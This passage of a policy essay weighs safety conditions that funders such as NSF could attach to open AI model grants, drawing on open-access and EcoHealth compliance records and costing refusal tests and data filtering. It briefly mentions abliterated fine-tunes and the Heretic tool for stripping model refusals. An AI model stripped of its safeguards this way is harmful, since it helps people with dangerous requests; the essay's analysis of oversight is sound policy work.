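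NSF has used its position to ask for openness. The project summary promises "powerful, well-documented, up-to-date, open models", and NSF presented the award as a way to speed up science and keep the United States ahead in AI. Its announcement doesn't mention refusals or misuse. The funding call did set a firm condition on student training, which NSF described as "essential", and the project summary accordingly includes a programme for early-career researchers.

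Ai2 has kept the promise of openness. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), research under the award had produced Molmo 2, a model that understands video, and nine new datasets by the time the project's computing cluster started up in May. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* also lists the Olmo 3 language models. But Ai2 had been releasing models with their training data and code since 2024, so the funders picked a developer that already shared their aim. Without the award, Ai2 would probably have released fewer or smaller models on similar terms.

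Complete openness also helps people the funders may not have had in mind. Featherless AI lists Ai2's Tulu 3 data among the training material for Dolphin V2 8B Abliterated. Ai2 published Tulu 3 before the award, but anyone can reuse the newer datasets in the same way.

Ai2's main private funder may affect its work more than any written condition. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him and several colleagues, including Hannaneh Hajishirzi, one of the NSF project's leaders. The Decoder linked the departures partly to a change in Ai2's main backer, which is now the Fund for Science and Technology, another organisation connected with the family of Ai2's founder, Paul Allen. According to GeekWire, the NSF and Nvidia commitment was unaffected. Ai2 was still making fully open releases at the end of November.

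### Conditions in other sciences

Research on other funders' conditions suggests that recipients often ignore them unless somebody checks. The council that spends settlement money from the Exxon Valdez oil spill required the researchers it funded to make their data public. In 2018, Jessica Couture and colleagues tried to obtain data from 315 projects the council had paid for and recovered data from 26% of them.

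Rules requiring researchers to make their papers free to read have worked better, particularly once funding depended on compliance. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, began withholding payments from researchers who broke its rule. *Nature* reported in 2014 that compliance had risen from 55% to 69% in about two years. Compliance rose from 75% to 82% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had started delaying further funding. Publishers were also making more papers free during those years, so the penalties may not explain all of the increase.

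A later comparison supports the same conclusion. In 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto found that about 90% of papers funded by NIH or Wellcome were free to read, compared with about a quarter of those funded by Canada's social science council. Canada's weaker enforcement may explain some of the gap, but publishing habits also differ between medicine and social science.

Safety conditions are harder to police. NIH required EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that funded research on bat coronaviruses, to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021, NIH said EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. The government suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and, in 2025, barred it from receiving federal money for five years. The condition was precise, but NIH relied on EcoHealth to report the result, and the penalty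 came years later.

A funder can check whether a model card includes a test result almost as easily as whether a paper is free to read. It is harder to check whether the developer tested honestly or left out a worrying result, which is closer to the problem NIH faces.

### A condition for a small grant

A funder making a fine-tuning grant of a few thousand dollars could require the developer to publish a safety result, whatever the outcome. The developer would test the original model and the fine-tune on the same prompts, report separate scores for needless refusals and for help with dangerous requests, and say on the model card whether any weakening of refusals was deliberate.

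The computing would cost very little. Five runs of a test the size of Nous's RefusalBench on two models would produce 1,660 answers. If each prompt and its answer total 600 tokens, an AI judge would read about a million tokens, which would cost around $3 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Generating the answers should take less than an hour on an H100.

The developer's time is the larger cost. If setting up the test took an eight-hour day at $50 an hour, it would cost $400, which is 8% of AI Grant's smallest award but under 1% of its largest. The funder could spare the developer this cost by running the test itself. It could also hold back the last tenth of the money or chip time until the results were on the model card.

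A ban on removing refusals would be much less useful, since anyone could remove them after release with Heretic, an abliteration tool. A funder has a better reason to refuse to pay for training a model on a real person's likeness or on malware, because that training gives the model abilities that abliteration can't.

### A condition for a large award

The developer of a new base model can do more, because it controls the training data. An award like Ai2's could require the developer, before each major release, to document its decision about filtering dangerous material, have outside testers try to restore what the filter removed, and publish a summary of the results. The funder could limit these requirements to models above a set level of ability, so that they didn't apply to every small experiment.

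Filtering ten times as much text as EleutherAI did for *Deep Ignorance* would take about 28,800 chip-hours, or $58,000 to $144,000 at the same rental prices. Two full-time testers for five years, at an assumed $250,000 a year each, would cost $2.5 million, and a new set of test questions might cost another $200,000. Together, these costs come to just under 2% of $152 million. Filtering the data several times would raise the total, but most of it would still be the testers' pay.

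NSF would also have to relax its demand for complete openness. If Ai2 published the filter's code, anyone could run it on public web pages and collect the documents that Ai2 had removed. The agreement would need to let Ai2 share the filter's search terms only with approved researchers.

### Objections

Developers who dislike a condition can look for another donor, as Dolphin's long list of sponsors suggests, or pay for a small project themselves. This is a strong objection to bans attached to small grants, but a weaker one to a requirement to publish test scores, because finding a new sponsor would usually take longer than running the test. Very few donors can replace $152 million, although Ai2 has other sources. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported that Google was also giving Ai2 $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop an open climate model.

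Another objection is that paperwork burdens small teams most. A company can ask its lawyers to read Meta's contract, while a student with a $5,000 grant has to read it alone. Funders can remove most of this burden by paying for the tests and keeping the condition to one paragraph, but someone still has to answer questions when a score looks wrong.

The most serious objection to safety conditions is that they could give private companies too much power. Meta can change its grant terms at any time, its decisions are final, and it caps most of its liability at $100. If several large companies agreed on a safety condition, they could decide what small developers may build without having to justify it to anyone. They already have some of this power when they choose whom to fund, and a written condition at least lets outsiders see what they want. Funders could reduce the risk by fixing the wording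 on the date of the award and letting someone independent hear appeals.

Public funders answer to elected governments, but they also have political aims. NSF's announcement linked the Ai2 award to the White House's AI plan and to America's "global AI dominance". An agency that can require tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons could also require tests of its political views, so the law or the funding call should define which harms a safety condition may cover.
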